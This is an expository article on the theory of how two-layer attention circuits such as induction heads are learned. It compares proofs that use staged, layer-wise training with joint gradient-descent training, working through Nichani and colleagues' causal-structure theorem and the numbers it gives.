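# Training attention layers one after another: proofs about multi-layer circuits compared with joint training

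## Two-layer attention circuits, and training in stages or all at once

A transformer, the kind of neural network used in large language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, or single symbols) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its characteristic component is the attention layer, which carries information from earlier positions in the sequence to later ones. Most transformers stack many attention layers, and some of what they do depends on circuits, which are small groups of weights that together perform one computation. These weights are often spread over more than one layer.

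Since 2024, theorists have proved in several settings that gradient descent, the usual training method, can find a two-layer circuit of this kind from an almost blank start. Many of these proofs concern an unusual schedule that trains one layer at a time while the others stay frozen, whereas ordinary training changes every layer at every step. This difference is sometimes harmless, but "harmless" covers several claims, and some can be true while others are false, even in a model with two weights.

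### Attention heads and the residual stream

A transformer first turns each token into a vector that encodes the token's identity and, in many designs, its position. An attention head then scores each position i against every position j ≤ i. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, write this score as xᵢᵀA xⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors at the two positions and A is a matrix of trainable weights. In a standard transformer, A is the product of the query and key matrices.

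The softmax function converts the scores into attention weights. The weight on position j is exp(scoreⱼ) / Σₖ exp(scoreₖ), so the weights are positive and add up to one. Equal scores give equal weights, and when one score is much larger than the others, its position gets nearly all the weight. A third matrix, the value matrix, transforms the vectors at the positions the head attends to, and the head outputs the weighted average of the transformed vectors.

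Each position also has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds its output to. Because the outputs are summed, it is hard to tell where each part of the vector came from. A disentangled transformer avoids this by appending each layer's output instead of adding it, so with one head per layer the vector doubles in length at each layer. Nichani and colleagues show that disentangled transformers and ordinary attention-only transformers can compute the same functions, but this does not imply that gradient descent follows the same path when training both.

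### An induction head on the string A B C A

Most of the proofs concern the induction head, a circuit that interpretability researchers first described in 2021 in small trained language models. It finds earlier occurrences of the current token and predicts the token that followed them. Given the string A B C A, for example, it matches the final A to the first one and predicts B.

In the first attention layer, each position attends to its parent, which here is the position before it, and stores a copy of that position's token. The B in second place then carries a stored A, the C carries a stored B, and the final A carries a stored C. In the second layer, the last position compares its own token, A, with the stored copies and attends to wherever they match. Only the second position has a stored A, so the layer reads the token there, which is B.

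How decisively it does so depends on the matching strength β, which multiplies the match score. If the first position, which has no parent, stores nothing, the weights are as follows.

| Position | Token | Stored copy | Match score | Attention weight, β = 0 | Attention weight, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 2 | B | A | β | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
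| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

At β = 0 the circuit gives A a probability of one half, because it only counts how often each token occurs. At β = 3 it gives B a probability of 0.87. The stored copies have no effect on the output at β = 0, so the prediction is the same however well or badly the first layer copies, and most of what follows about training depends on this.

One layer has difficulty doing the whole job because, without the first layer, nothing at the second position indicates that an A came before it. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) study the version of the task that asks for the token after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. They prove that the product of a one-layer transformer's number of heads, vector length and bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to the sequence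 length n. With two layers, a constant number of heads, constant vector length and about log n bits suffice.

The argument treats the transformer as a messaging scheme. Alice holds k bits and writes them into every second position of a string. Bob holds an index, and he puts a special symbol just before the bit with that index and again at the end of the string. Solving the induction task at the last position then means outputting the bit that Bob marked. In a one-layer model, the attention output at that position is a ratio of two sums, and Alice can compute her share of each sum without knowing where Bob's mark is. A small model would therefore let her send Bob a short message from which he could recover any bit he chose, which is impossible because such a message needs at least k bits.

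So two layers can do the task with the right weights, but no choice of weights is enough for one small layer. Whether training finds the right weights for two layers is a separate question.

### Markov chains that change with every sequence

To study training, theorists need a task that an induction head solves and that they can analyse mathematically. The usual choice is the in-context Markov chain. In a Markov chain, the distribution of each token depends only on the token before it. A transition matrix lists the probabilities, with one row for each current token and one column for each possible next token. In the in-context version, every training sequence has its own random transition matrix, so memorising a matrix doesn't help and the model has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024)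 mostly used chains with two or three states and drew each row of the matrix uniformly from all possible probability distributions.

In the sequence A B A A B A B A, a model that only counts tokens finds five As and three Bs, and predicts A. Edelman and colleagues call this the unigram strategy. Their better bigram strategy looks only at the tokens that have followed A so far, which are B, A, B and B, and gives B a probability of three quarters. The two-layer circuit computes exactly this fraction when its matching strength is large, because its second layer averages the tokens at the positions with a stored A (the second, fourth, fifth and seventh). An ideal Bayesian who began with the uniform prior would give B a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or two thirds, but the gap closes as the counts grow.

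This induction head averages over all earlier occurrences of the current token, unlike the one in the impossibility proof, which uses only the most recent. Nichani and colleagues allow any fixed pattern in which each position depends on at most one earlier position, its parent, which need not be the previous token. In a list of questions and answers, for example, each answer's parent is its question, and the first layer has to learn that pattern to copy from the parent.

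### Loss, gradient descent and gradient flow

Training measures error with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If B follows A B C A, the circuit above has a loss of about 1.39 at β = 0 and about 0.14 at β = 3. On a Markov chain, even a perfect model has a positive loss, since the next token is random. The circuit gives zero probability to any token that hasn't appeared in the sequence, so the loss would be infinite if such a token came next. To prevent this, the proofs usually add a small constant inside the logarithm.

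Most of the theory uses the population loss, which is the average loss over the whole data distribution. A real training run estimates this loss from a finite sample, which introduces sampling noise. Using the population loss is therefore a simplification, separate from that of training the layers in stages.

Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow a smooth curve that can be analyzed with calculus. Running gradient flow for time t corresponds to taking about t/η steps of gradient descent, where η is the learning rate. This conversion matters for claims about speed, because training in stages may use a different learning rate in each stage.

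### Two weights that need each other

Staged training updates only one group of weights at a time and leaves the rest frozen; it also goes by the name of layer-wise training. Joint training updates all weights at every step. The smallest model that shows the difference has two weights, u and v, and outputs their product. Let the correct output be 1 and the loss L = (1 − uv)²/2. One can think of u as the first layer's copying and of v as the second layer's matching strength, since if either is zero the model outputs nothing useful. The gradients are

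∂L/∂u = −v(1 − uv) and ∂L/∂v = −u(1 − uv).

Each weight's gradient has the other weight as a factor. While v is tiny, u's gradient is therefore close to zero, however wrong the output is, and vice versa. If both weights start at exactly zero, training never changes either of them.

If we freeze v at a nonzero value v₀ and train only u, the loss becomes a parabola in u with its minimum at u = 1/v₀. Under gradient flow, the error 1 − uv₀ shrinks in proportion to exp(−v₀²t).

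When both weights can change, the equations are nonlinear and have to be solved together. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) did this for networks whose layers are all linear, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They observed that u² − v² stays constant during training, so the pair of weights moves along a hyperbola. If u and v start equal they stay equal, and their product p obeys dp/dt = 2p(1 − p). The solution is an S-shaped curve in which p stays nearly flat for a long time while both weights are small, rises fast once each is large enough to speed up the other's growth, and then levels off.

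It is worth putting numbers in. Start both schedules at u = v = 0.1, where the product is 0.01, and ask when it reaches 0.99. Joint training needs about 4.6 units of time and is heading for u = v = 1. Staged training, with v frozen at 0.1, needs about 460 units and is heading for u = 10. Both models end up computing the same function. They have different weights, they took routes of different shape, and one took a hundred times as long as the other. (A learning rate a hundred times larger for u would remove that last difference, which shows how much a step count can owe to the choice of schedule.)

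The starting point also affects whether joint training works. From u = 0.1 and v = −0.1, joint training shrinks both weights towards zero and stalls there, at a loss of one half. Staged training with v frozen at −0.1 moves u to −10 and succeeds. Joint training fails completely only if the weights start on the line u = −v, which a random start will practically never produce, but starting near that line delays training for a long time.

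The toy model is misleading in one respect. In it, u can compensate for a small v by growing to 10, which leaves nothing for a second stage to learn. An attention weight cannot exceed one, so a model with a perfect first layer still predicts badly if its matching strength is weak. The second stage is therefore still needed.

### What freezing buys, and what it leaves open

The same coupling appears inside a single attention layer. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (2023), which studies transformers trained on documents with mixed topics, notes that the gradient of the key matrix contains the query matrix, so when both start near zero, both receive small gradients, while the value matrix grows quickly. The analysis therefore freezes attention at uniform weights and trains only the value matrix, which makes the problem convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. It then freezes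 the value matrix and optimizes the attention weights.

Training in stages similarly simplifies proofs about two-layer circuits. With the second layer frozen, a proof can follow the first layer's gradient without having to account for a shifting target. When the second stage begins, the first layer is already in a known state. Researchers can also choose the length and step size of each stage to suit the proof. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) describes its own three-stage schedule as "primarily used for analytical convenience".

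Such a proof doesn't cover any effect that depends on the frozen weights moving. In joint training, those weights might have stayed nearly still, in which case freezing them is a good approximation. They might also have grown early and sped up the first layer's learning, as in the toy example, or settled into a cruder strategy and weakened the first layer's learning signal. Edelman and colleagues found that this signal depends on how close the second layer is to its correct weights, and a schedule that holds the second layer fixed removes that dependence. Showing what happens when both layers train together requires a further theorem or, failing that, an experiment.

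Any proof about staged training raises four questions about joint training. Does joint training reach the same circuit, with the same division of labour between the layers, or only an equally low loss? Do the components form in the same order? Does the number of steps each component needs grow in the same way with sequence length or another measure of problem size? Does joint training succeed as often across random initializations?

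The last of these can favour either schedule. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) includes a task that requires attention to two target symbols at once. Under joint training, two of the model's four heads came close to the ideal preference for the target symbols. Under a three-phase schedule, one head did, while the other averaged only about 0.4. In many of the three-phase runs, the second target got little more attention than irrelevant symbols.

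Researchers most often check the endpoint of training, but a correct endpoint is weak evidence of order or timescale because many paths lead to the same weights. The finished circuit looks the same whether copying formed before, after or alongside matching, and however long each took. In the experiments in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, for example, joint training arrived at roughly the value matrix and attention pattern that the staged analysis predicts. The two stages themselves appeared under suitable settings. In a four-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia from weights near zero, the value matrices grew during roughly the first 100 steps, and the key and query matrices grew only after that. But the paper reports that with common default settings, training usually doesn't show two visible stages.

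## Causal structure: first layer, then second

Nichani and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2024) prove a theorem about staged training and run experiments on joint training, using the same kind of task for both. The theorem and experiments are not fully separate, because the structure of the simplified model in the proof is based on the weights that joint training produced.

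### The task

Each of the T positions in a sequence has at most one parent, set by a graph that is the same for every sequence. A position without a parent is a root. Each sequence has its own transition matrix π, where π(s′ | s) is the probability that a token is s′ when its parent token is s.

To generate a sequence, one draws π from a fixed prior. Each root's token comes from the stationary distribution μ of π, which gives the long-run frequency of every symbol. Every other token except the last comes from the row of π for its parent's token. The last token is drawn uniformly from the S symbols, so that the model also has to predict well after rare ones. The target is a fresh draw from the row of π for that last token.

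In-context Markov chains and lists of question-and-answer pairs are both special cases of this task.

Some graphs make it impossible to estimate π from the sequence. If position 1 were the parent of every later position, for example, the sequence would contain samples from only one row of π, and no model could estimate the other rows from it. The proof accounts for this with an effective sequence length, T_eff, which is T divided by the largest number of leaves (positions without children) in any one tree of the graph. T_eff equals T for Markov chains and for question-and-answer pairs. When nearly every position is a child of position 1, T_eff is close to 1 and the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

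The proof also needs five conditions, all stated with one constant γ > 0:

- Every entry of π is larger than γ/S.
- The rows of π differ enough from μ: the squared distances between them add up to at least γ²/S.
- Relabelling the symbols leaves the prior unchanged.
- Averaged over the prior, every entry of π is 1/S.
- At most a fraction 1 − γ of the positions are roots.

The fourth condition looks like a technicality, but without it the first layer can learn the wrong thing, as an example below will show.

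### The reduced model and Algorithm 1

The model in the proof has two trainable matrices, A₁ and A₂:

f = Xᵀ softmax( softmax(A₁) X A₂ᵀ x_T ).

In the formula, X has one row per position, with a 1 in the column of that position's token and 0 elsewhere, and x_T is the last row written as a column. A₁ is a T × T matrix whose entry (i, j) is the score that position i gives to position j, for j ≤ i. These scores depend only on the positions. Row i of softmax(A₁)X is the stored copy at position i, a weighted average of the tokens up to that point. A₂ is an S × S matrix that compares the stored copies with the current token. The outer softmax turns the comparisons into attention weights, and multiplying by Xᵀ adds up the weights by token, giving a probability for each symbol.

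When A₂ is β times the identity matrix, β is the matching strength. Position i's score is then β times the share of its first-layer attention that falls on positions holding the current token.

The reduced model is a small part of the one that Nichani and colleagues train in their experiments. With S = 10 and T = 20, a two-layer disentangled transformer with one head per layer has 900 weights in its first attention matrix, 3,600 in its second and 1,200 in its output matrix. The reduced model has only 210 trainable weights in the first attention matrix and 100 in the second. In the proof, the other weights stay fixed at zero throughout training, except for an identity block in the output matrix that reads off the token. These fixed values are close to those that joint training found.

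Algorithm 1 is the training schedule for the remaining weights:

1. Start with A₁ = 0 and A₂ = β₀I, where I is the identity matrix and β₀ is small and positive.
2. Train A₁ for τ₁ steps at learning rate η₁, with A₂ frozen.
3. Train A₂ for τ₂ steps at learning rate η₂, with A₁ frozen.

Setting A₁ to zero makes each position i attend equally to all i positions available to it. The loss is the population cross-entropy, with a constant ε = T_eff^(−1/2) added inside the logarithm.

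### Stage 1: the gradient finds the parent

Let the current token be s, and let zᵢ be the share of position i's first-layer attention that falls on positions with token s. The second layer's attention weights are softmax(β₀z). Since β₀ is small, a first-order approximation gives position i the weight

1/T + (β₀/T)(zᵢ − z̄),

where z̄ is the average of the zᵢ. Adding up the weights of all positions with token s′ gives the model's probability for s′:

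f(s′) ≈ μ̂(s′) + (β₀/T) Σᵢ (1[sᵢ = s′] − μ̂(s′)) zᵢ.

Here μ̂(s′) is the frequency of s′ in the sequence, and 1[sᵢ = s′] is 1 if position i holds s′ and 0 otherwise. The leading term is the unigram strategy of counting tokens. The correction raises the probability of s′ if positions holding s′ tend to attend to s. A₁ affects the loss only through this correction.

Differentiating the logarithm in the loss divides this correction by f(s′), which is close to μ̂(s′) and, in long sequences, to μ(s′). Let aⱼ be the attention that position i currently gives to position j. The gradient for entry (i, j) of A₁ is then approximately

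−(β₀/(ST)) · aⱼ (gᵢⱼ − Σₖ aₖgᵢₖ), with gᵢⱼ = E[ Σ π(s′ | s)/μ(s′) · P(sⱼ = s, sᵢ = s′) ] − 1.

The sum inside the expectation is over all pairs of symbols s and s′, and the expectation is over the prior. The factor 1/S comes from the uniformly random last token. The factor 1/T comes from the second layer, which still spreads its attention almost evenly, so each position contributes only a 1/T share of the output. Gradient descent raises the scores whose gᵢⱼ is above the row's current attention-weighted average and lowers the others.

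It remains to find the j with the largest gᵢⱼ. If j is the parent of i, the joint probability P(sⱼ = s, sᵢ = s′) equals μ(s)π(s′ | s), and so

gᵢⱼ = E[ Σ μ(s) π(s′ | s)² / μ(s′) ] − 1.

This is the χ² mutual information between the two tokens, given π. It measures how far their joint distribution is from independence.

For any other earlier position, gᵢⱼ combines the parent's transition probabilities with the joint distribution of a different pair, so it is not itself a mutual information. Nichani and colleagues bound it by the average of two mutual informations, the χ² information between i and its parent and that between i and j. By the data processing inequality, if one variable affects a second only through a third, it cannot carry more information about the second than the third does. In a tree, every path from an earlier position j to i runs through i's parent, so sⱼ carries less information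 about sᵢ than the parent's token does. Each further step along the path multiplies the information by at most 1 − γ. The parent's entry therefore exceeds every other entry by at least γ³/(2S).

A Markov chain on two symbols shows where the inequality helps and where it doesn't. If the next token equals the current one with probability q, then g at distance k is (2q − 1)^(k+1).

| Position that i attends to | q = 0.9 | q = 0.1 | Average of the two |
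|---|---|---|---|
| i itself | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |
| i − 1 (the parent) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| i − 2 | 0.51 | −0.51 | 0 |
| i − 3 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

If every sequence had q = 0.9, position i itself would have the largest entry. The first layer would learn to store each position's own token, the second layer would attend to earlier copies of the current token, and the model would predict that the current token repeats. This prediction is sensible when tokens repeat 90% of the time, but the circuit is not an induction head. If q is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, repetition is useless on average and the parent has the largest entry. The condition that π averages to 1/S guarantees this in general, because it makes gᵢᵢ zero.

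Given the mutual information between every pair of positions, an algorithm could recover the graph by choosing, for each position, the earlier position that shares the most information with it. This rule is a special case of the Chow–Liu algorithm, a 1968 method for fitting trees to data. Gradient descent approximates the rule in stage 1.

Given π, a root's token is independent of all earlier tokens, so its gᵢⱼ is zero for every earlier j and averages zero for j = i. The root's row therefore hardly changes, and the root keeps attending almost equally to everything before it. It stores an average of the tokens so far, which the second layer must be trained to outweigh. The proof's error bound is too weak to guarantee near-equal attention for the earliest roots (roughly the first √T log T positions of a Markov-like graph), but they are a vanishing fraction of a long sequence.

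### How long stage 1 takes, and why β₀ is so small

The factor aⱼ in the gradient makes the start slow, since a position with many predecessors initially gives its parent as little as 1/T of its attention. Together with the 1/T share in the output, this means that the parent's score gains on its rivals by an amount of order η₁β₀/T² per step. To outweigh up to T rivals in the softmax, it needs a lead of about log T. Getting the attention from one half to within order 1/T of one takes a similar time, because progress also slows as 1 − aⱼ shrinks. The total is

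τ₁ of order T² log T / (η₁β₀).

The proof requires β₀ to be at most of order T_eff^(−3/2) so that the linear approximation is accurate. The approximation changes gᵢⱼ by up to order β₀/ε², because the loss divides by predicted probabilities that can be as small as ε. With ε = T_eff^(−1/2), the change is of order β₀T_eff, and the proof needs it to be no larger than T_eff^(−1/2), the size of the sampling error within a sequence. For T_eff = 1,000, β₀ may be at most about 0.00003 times a constant. The proof does not show that training would fail with a larger β₀.

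It does affect the timescale, though. If T_eff = T and β₀ takes its largest permitted value, η₁τ₁ is of order T^(7/2) log T. Apart from the logarithm, doubling the sequence length multiplies this bound by about eleven. The product η₁τ₁ measures the timescale better than the number of steps does, because the lemmas for this stage put no upper limit on η₁.

### Stage 2: one number grows

A₂ has S² entries, but its effect on attention depends on only one number. Because the prior is symmetric across symbols, the population gradient has one value for all the diagonal entries of A₂ and another for all the off-diagonal ones. Adding the same constant to every entry shifts all the attention scores equally, which leaves the softmax output unchanged, so only the difference between the diagonal and off-diagonal values matters. This difference is the matching strength β, which starts at β₀.

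With A₁ frozen at its stage 1 values, zᵢ is close to 1 if the token at i's parent is the current token s, and close to 0 if it is another token. For most roots i, zᵢ is close to μ(s). Nichani and colleagues substitute these values into the derivative of the loss with respect to β and find that, in long sequences, β increases at a rate close to a weighted sum of divergences between the rows of π and μ. These divergences are similar to the χ² divergence but use a convex function that depends on β, so they cannot be negative. The sum is at least ½γ⁸S⁻⁶e^(−2β). Stronger matching therefore lowers the loss as long as the current token is informative about the next one.

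This lower bound shrinks as β grows, while the error from estimating frequencies in a finite sequence is of order e^β √(log T) / T_eff^(1/4). The proof can follow β only while the bound exceeds the error, which means until e^β is of order T_eff^(1/12), up to a logarithmic factor. At that point β is of order log T_eff, and the algorithm stops. The time needed satisfies

η₂τ₂ of order T_eff^(1/6), again up to logarithms, with η₂ at most 1.

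The proof guarantees only a modest β at any realistic length. If we ignore the constants and logarithms, e^β is about 3.2 for a T_eff of one million, so β is about 1.15. In the string A B C A from the earlier table, that would put about half of the attention on the matching position, compared with 0.87 at β = 3. Beyond that point, the proof's estimates no longer determine the sign of the gradient, so β may keep growing.

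### Theorem 1

Under the conditions above, and if T_eff is at least some polynomial in 1/γ and S, there are values of ε, η₁, η₂, τ₁ and τ₂ for which Algorithm 1 ends with two properties:

- Every position that has a parent gives it at least 1 − O(1/T) of its first-layer attention.
- The loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most order log T / T_eff^(cγ), where c > 0 is a constant that does not depend on γ or S.

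The theorem gives a strong guarantee on attention but a much weaker one on loss. The prediction error after stage 2 is of order e^(−βγ/2), and since e^β only reaches about T_eff^(1/12), the error bound falls like T_eff^(−γ/24). The conditions require γ to be below 1, so even in the most favourable case, halving this bound takes an effective length about 2²⁴, or 17 million, times greater. The theorem establishes that the loss tends to its minimum as sequences get longer, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of the loss at a particular length.

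Another theorem covers transition matrices that the prior would rarely or never produce. If every entry of such a matrix exceeds γ/S, the trained model's predictions are accurate to the same order with probability at least 0.99. This suggests that the model estimates π from the sequence and has not memorised features of the prior.

Both theorems use the population loss. Nichani and colleagues sketch an extension to finite samples, where on the order of T_eff log T training sequences suffice. Stage 1 carries over almost unchanged. In stage 2, sampling noise breaks the symmetry that reduced A₂ to one number, so they replace the stage with a single large gradient step on a fresh set of sequences. This gets β to the right size but makes the schedule even less like ordinary training.

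### Where the proof uses the freeze

Some steps hold for any schedule, and others would need a new argument if both matrices moved.

| Step | Does it use the freeze? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear approximation of the outer softmax | Yes, of A₂ | The second layer's scores can't exceed β₀, so the prediction stays close to token frequencies for all τ₁ steps |
| The parent has the largest gᵢⱼ | No | This is a property of the data, though gᵢⱼ describes the gradient only while the linear approximation holds |
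| Bound on τ₁ | Yes, of A₂ | Both β₀ and gᵢⱼ stay essentially constant while A₁ changes |
| A₂ reduces to one number | No | The symmetry of the prior gives this for every A₁ |
| β increases | Yes, of A₁ | The stored copies are nearly correct from the first step of stage 2 |
| Bound on τ₂ | Yes, of A₁ | The lower bound on β's growth assumes those nearly correct copies throughout |

Freezing A₁ during stage 2 is the less important of the two freezes, because A₁ would probably change little if it could still move. Once a row's attention has concentrated on its parent, the factors in its gradient are of order 1/T, and stage 2 is short. This is a rough estimate from the proof's formulas, and Nichani and colleagues did not need to make it rigorous.

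Freezing A₂ during stage 1 is a much larger intervention. It holds the matching strength at a tiny value for a time of order T^(7/2), although stage 2 needs only about T^(1/6) to grow it to its final size. Without the freeze, the matching strength could also grow early, because uniform first-layer attention already includes a small contribution from each parent. The main question about the unfrozen model is how quickly it would grow compared with the first layer. If it grew substantially before the first layer had found the parents, the prediction would move away from token frequencies and gᵢⱼ would no longer describe the gradient. The first layer might still find the parents, perhaps even sooner, but this proof would not cover that case.

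### What joint training produced

The main experiments train all the matrices of a two-layer disentangled transformer together by gradient descent, starting with every entry at zero. The sequences have S = 10 symbols and T = 20 positions, and each step uses a batch of 1,024 sequences. (In the proof's schedule, A₂ could not start at zero, since a frozen A₂ = 0 would give A₁ no gradient at all.)

Nichani and colleagues find that nearly all entries remain small after training except in three blocks. In the first attention matrix, the block that compares positions with positions matches the graph, with large entries where i meets its parent. In the second, a block close to a multiple of the identity compares the current token with the stored copies. In the output matrix, another block close to a multiple of the identity outputs the tokens that the second layer attends to. The same blocks appear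 for a Markov chain, question-and-answer pairs and a random graph. This is good evidence that joint training reaches the circuit in the theorem, with each layer playing the same role. It also supports the reduced model, since nothing forced the thousands of other weights to stay small.

However, these runs are well outside the theorem's range. The rows of π are random probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1. Such rows tend to put most of their probability on one or two symbols and practically none on some of the others, so any γ that satisfied the first condition would be tiny. Twenty positions are also too few for estimates that hold only at large T_eff. The experiments suggest that the circuit forms under broader conditions than the proof covers, but they don't test the proof's rates.

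The paper also gives inconsistent learning rates without explaining the difference. The main text gives an initial value of 1 with cosine decay (a gradual reduction along a cosine curve) over 2¹⁷ (131,072) steps, whereas the appendix gives 0.3 for all single-parent runs. This hardly matters for the final weights, but comparing the length of these runs with τ₁ and τ₂ requires knowing which value applies.

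Nichani and colleagues tested 20 random graphs with T = 20 and S = 3, in which each position was a root with probability one half and otherwise had a random earlier position as its parent. On average, positions with a parent placed 0.837 of their first-layer attention on it, with a standard deviation of 0.054 across graphs. Uniform attention would place about 0.14 there. The average was high at all positions, and the small spread suggests that no graph failed outright. The result is compatible with the theorem's 1 − O(1/T), but almost any result at a single value of T would be, because the theorem doesn't specify the constant.

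Another set of runs used a more standard transformer, whose layers add their outputs to the residual stream. It had 30-dimensional vectors and a small feedforward network between the attention layers. The token and position vectors were random and fixed, so training was not fully joint. Averaged over 1,024 sequences, the first layer's attention again roughly matched the graph. The one departure from the theory was that roots in the random graph seemed to attend to the first token of the sequence instead of spreading their attention evenly. The reported evidence for this architecture covers only the first layer, so it supports first-layer copying but does not test second-layer matching.

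In the remaining experiments, each non-root token has two or three parents, and the first layer has one head for each of a token's parents. The proof does not cover this case, which needed a separate analysis. Starting the attention weights at zero fails here because identical heads receive identical gradients and stay identical. Nichani and colleagues therefore initialized them at random, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They trained on sequences in which each token depends on the previous two tokens, the previous three, or the previous one and another about halfway back. In all three cases, each head learned to attend to a different parent.

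All the figures of experimental results show attention patterns or weights at the end of training. None tracks the two layers during training, so joint training could have learned to copy first, strengthened the matching first, or done both together.

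## The same causal-structure model with both layers trained at once

Nichani and colleagues don't analyse their reduced model with both matrices trained at once, but their formulas are enough to work out how that training would begin. The calculation below is a rough extension of their stage 1 analysis. It ignores ε, the small constant inside the logarithm, and assumes a Markov chain, so the parent of position i is i − 1 and T_eff equals T.

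### One formula for both gradients

In stage 1, a small matching strength β makes the prediction nearly linear in β. Substituting that approximation into the loss, and expanding the logarithm to first order, gives

L ≈ L₀ − (β/(ST)) F, with F = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ gᵢⱼ.

Here L₀ is the loss of a model that only counts tokens, aᵢⱼ is the first-layer attention that position i gives to position j, and gᵢⱼ is the quantity from stage 1 that is largest when j is the parent of i. F is therefore large when the first layer already attends to informative positions. The two gradients follow directly:

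- −∂L/∂β ≈ F/(ST)
- −∂L/∂A₁(i, j) ≈ (β/(ST)) aᵢⱼ (gᵢⱼ − Σₖ aᵢₖgᵢₖ)

The second expression is the stage 1 gradient with the frozen β₀ replaced by a β that changes during training. Unlike the first expression, it has β as a factor. At β = 0 the first layer therefore gets no gradient, while the second layer gets one as long as F is positive.

F is positive from the start because uniform attention gives the parent a weight of 1/i. The reduced model can therefore leave β = 0, whereas the toy model with two weights stays at zero if it starts there.

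Let I be the parent's mutual information, so that gᵢⱼ = I when j is the parent. Under uniform attention, each row i that has a parent contributes I/i to F through that parent. Positions 1 and T have no parent, so these contributions come from rows 2 to T − 1 and sum to roughly I log T. Other earlier positions also contribute, but they change the total only by a factor that depends on how quickly correlations decay along the chain. In the earlier two-symbol example, with q equal to 0.9 or 0.1, that factor is at most 2.8.

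### Which layer moves first

To compare speeds, we need to know how fast gradient descent moves β when A₂ is a full S × S matrix. The derivative above treats β as a single weight, but in the model it is spread over the entries of A₂, and the update rule that Nichani and colleagues derive divides the speed by S − 1. With both learning rates equal to one,

dβ/dt ≈ I log T / (S(S − 1)T).

For the first layer, let Dᵢ be the parent's lead in row i, meaning its score minus the score that position i gives to itself. Since gᵢᵢ is zero, the lead starts to grow at the rate

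dDᵢ/dt ≈ βI / (STi).

Dividing one rate by the other removes I and the time variable, and integrating from β = 0 gives

Dᵢ ≈ (S − 1)β² / (2i log T).

By the time β reaches one, the lead is therefore about (S − 1)/(2i log T). The parent gets half of the attention in row i when its lead is log(i − 1), assuming the other positions have equal scores. The table uses S = 10 and T = 20, as in the main experiments.

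| Row i | Lead at β = 1 | Lead needed for half the attention | Parent's attention at the start | Parent's attention at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 19 | 0.08 | 2.9 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Row 2 has only two possible positions, so it starts at one half and improves noticeably. In row 19, the first layer has hardly begun to learn when the matching strength is already of order one. So if both layers train at the same rate from a tiny β, this model strengthens its matching before the first layer has learned what to copy at most positions, which is the reverse of the order in Algorithm 1.

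These numbers are accurate only to within a factor of about two. The formula for gᵢⱼ uses the long-run token frequencies μ, whereas the model uses the frequencies in one short sequence. Correcting for this subtracts roughly I from F, which is negligible in a long sequence but halves the speed of β at T = 20. The lead in row 19 would then be about 0.16, still far below 2.9.

The order in which the layers learn depends on details that have little to do with the circuit. If the first layer had one trainable score for "the previous position", shared by all rows, instead of a separate score in each row, the gradients from all the rows would add up and the factor i log T would disappear from the denominator. The lead at β = 1 would then be roughly (S − 1)/2, or 4.5, and most of the gap between the layers would be gone. The optimizer also matters. *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*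 (2024), which studies a single attention layer, notes that Adam and similar methods set a separate learning rate for each weight from its past and current gradients. Such a method partly cancels the difference in gradient size that puts β ahead here.

### What follows, and where the calculation stops

Letting β grow early may well speed up the first layer's training, because the proof's bound on the length of stage 1 is inversely proportional to β₀. If β were of order one and the same formula still applied, the bound would fall from order T^(7/2) log T to order T² log T. β reaches order one in only about T/log T time, which would add little to the total.

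The condition in that estimate is doubtful because the linear approximation breaks down at about the point where the comparison becomes interesting. The parent might still be the best position to attend to, but the data processing inequality doesn't guarantee this once gᵢⱼ no longer describes the first layer's gradient.

The growth of β could also slow or reverse. While first-layer attention is nearly uniform, late positions store averages over many tokens, and these averages are similar. The earliest positions store averages over only a few tokens, and these averages vary a lot between sequences. A strong second layer would therefore pick out early positions partly by chance, which might raise the loss enough to push β back down until copying improves.

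The calculation gives the order in which the two layers start to change in the reduced model, but not the endpoint. The joint training runs by Nichani and colleagues ended at the expected circuit, but they used a larger model. Its output matrix started at zero, so the first step could change only that matrix, and its first layer could affect the output along routes that the reduced model removes. The calculation is therefore a weak guide to the early steps of those runs, and measuring the order in which layers start to change under joint training requires separate experiments.

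### Unequal learning rates as a substitute for freezing

Freezing A₂ is the extreme case of giving it a much smaller learning rate than A₁. If the proof also works when A₂'s rate is small but nonzero, it covers an unusual form of joint training.

For the stage 1 argument to survive, β has to stay within its permitted size, of order T^(−3/2), until the first layer has found the parents. With β that small, this takes η₁τ₁ of order T^(7/2) log T. If β keeps its initial speed of order log T/T throughout, it grows by about (η₂/η₁) T^(5/2) log² T. Keeping this below T^(−3/2) requires

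η₂/η₁ of order T^(−4)/log² T,

which is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ at T = 20.

Even this is too generous, because as the first layer improves, F rises from about I log T towards IT, and the speed of β rises with it, to order one. The first layer learns the parents of early rows first, so β would be moving at close to its top speed for much of the stage. Nichani and colleagues prove an upper limit of order one on this speed in stage 2, and using that limit here gives a safer ratio of T^(−5)/log T. This is about 10⁻⁷ at T = 20 and about 10⁻¹⁶ at T = 1,000, which is so small that β is practically frozen.

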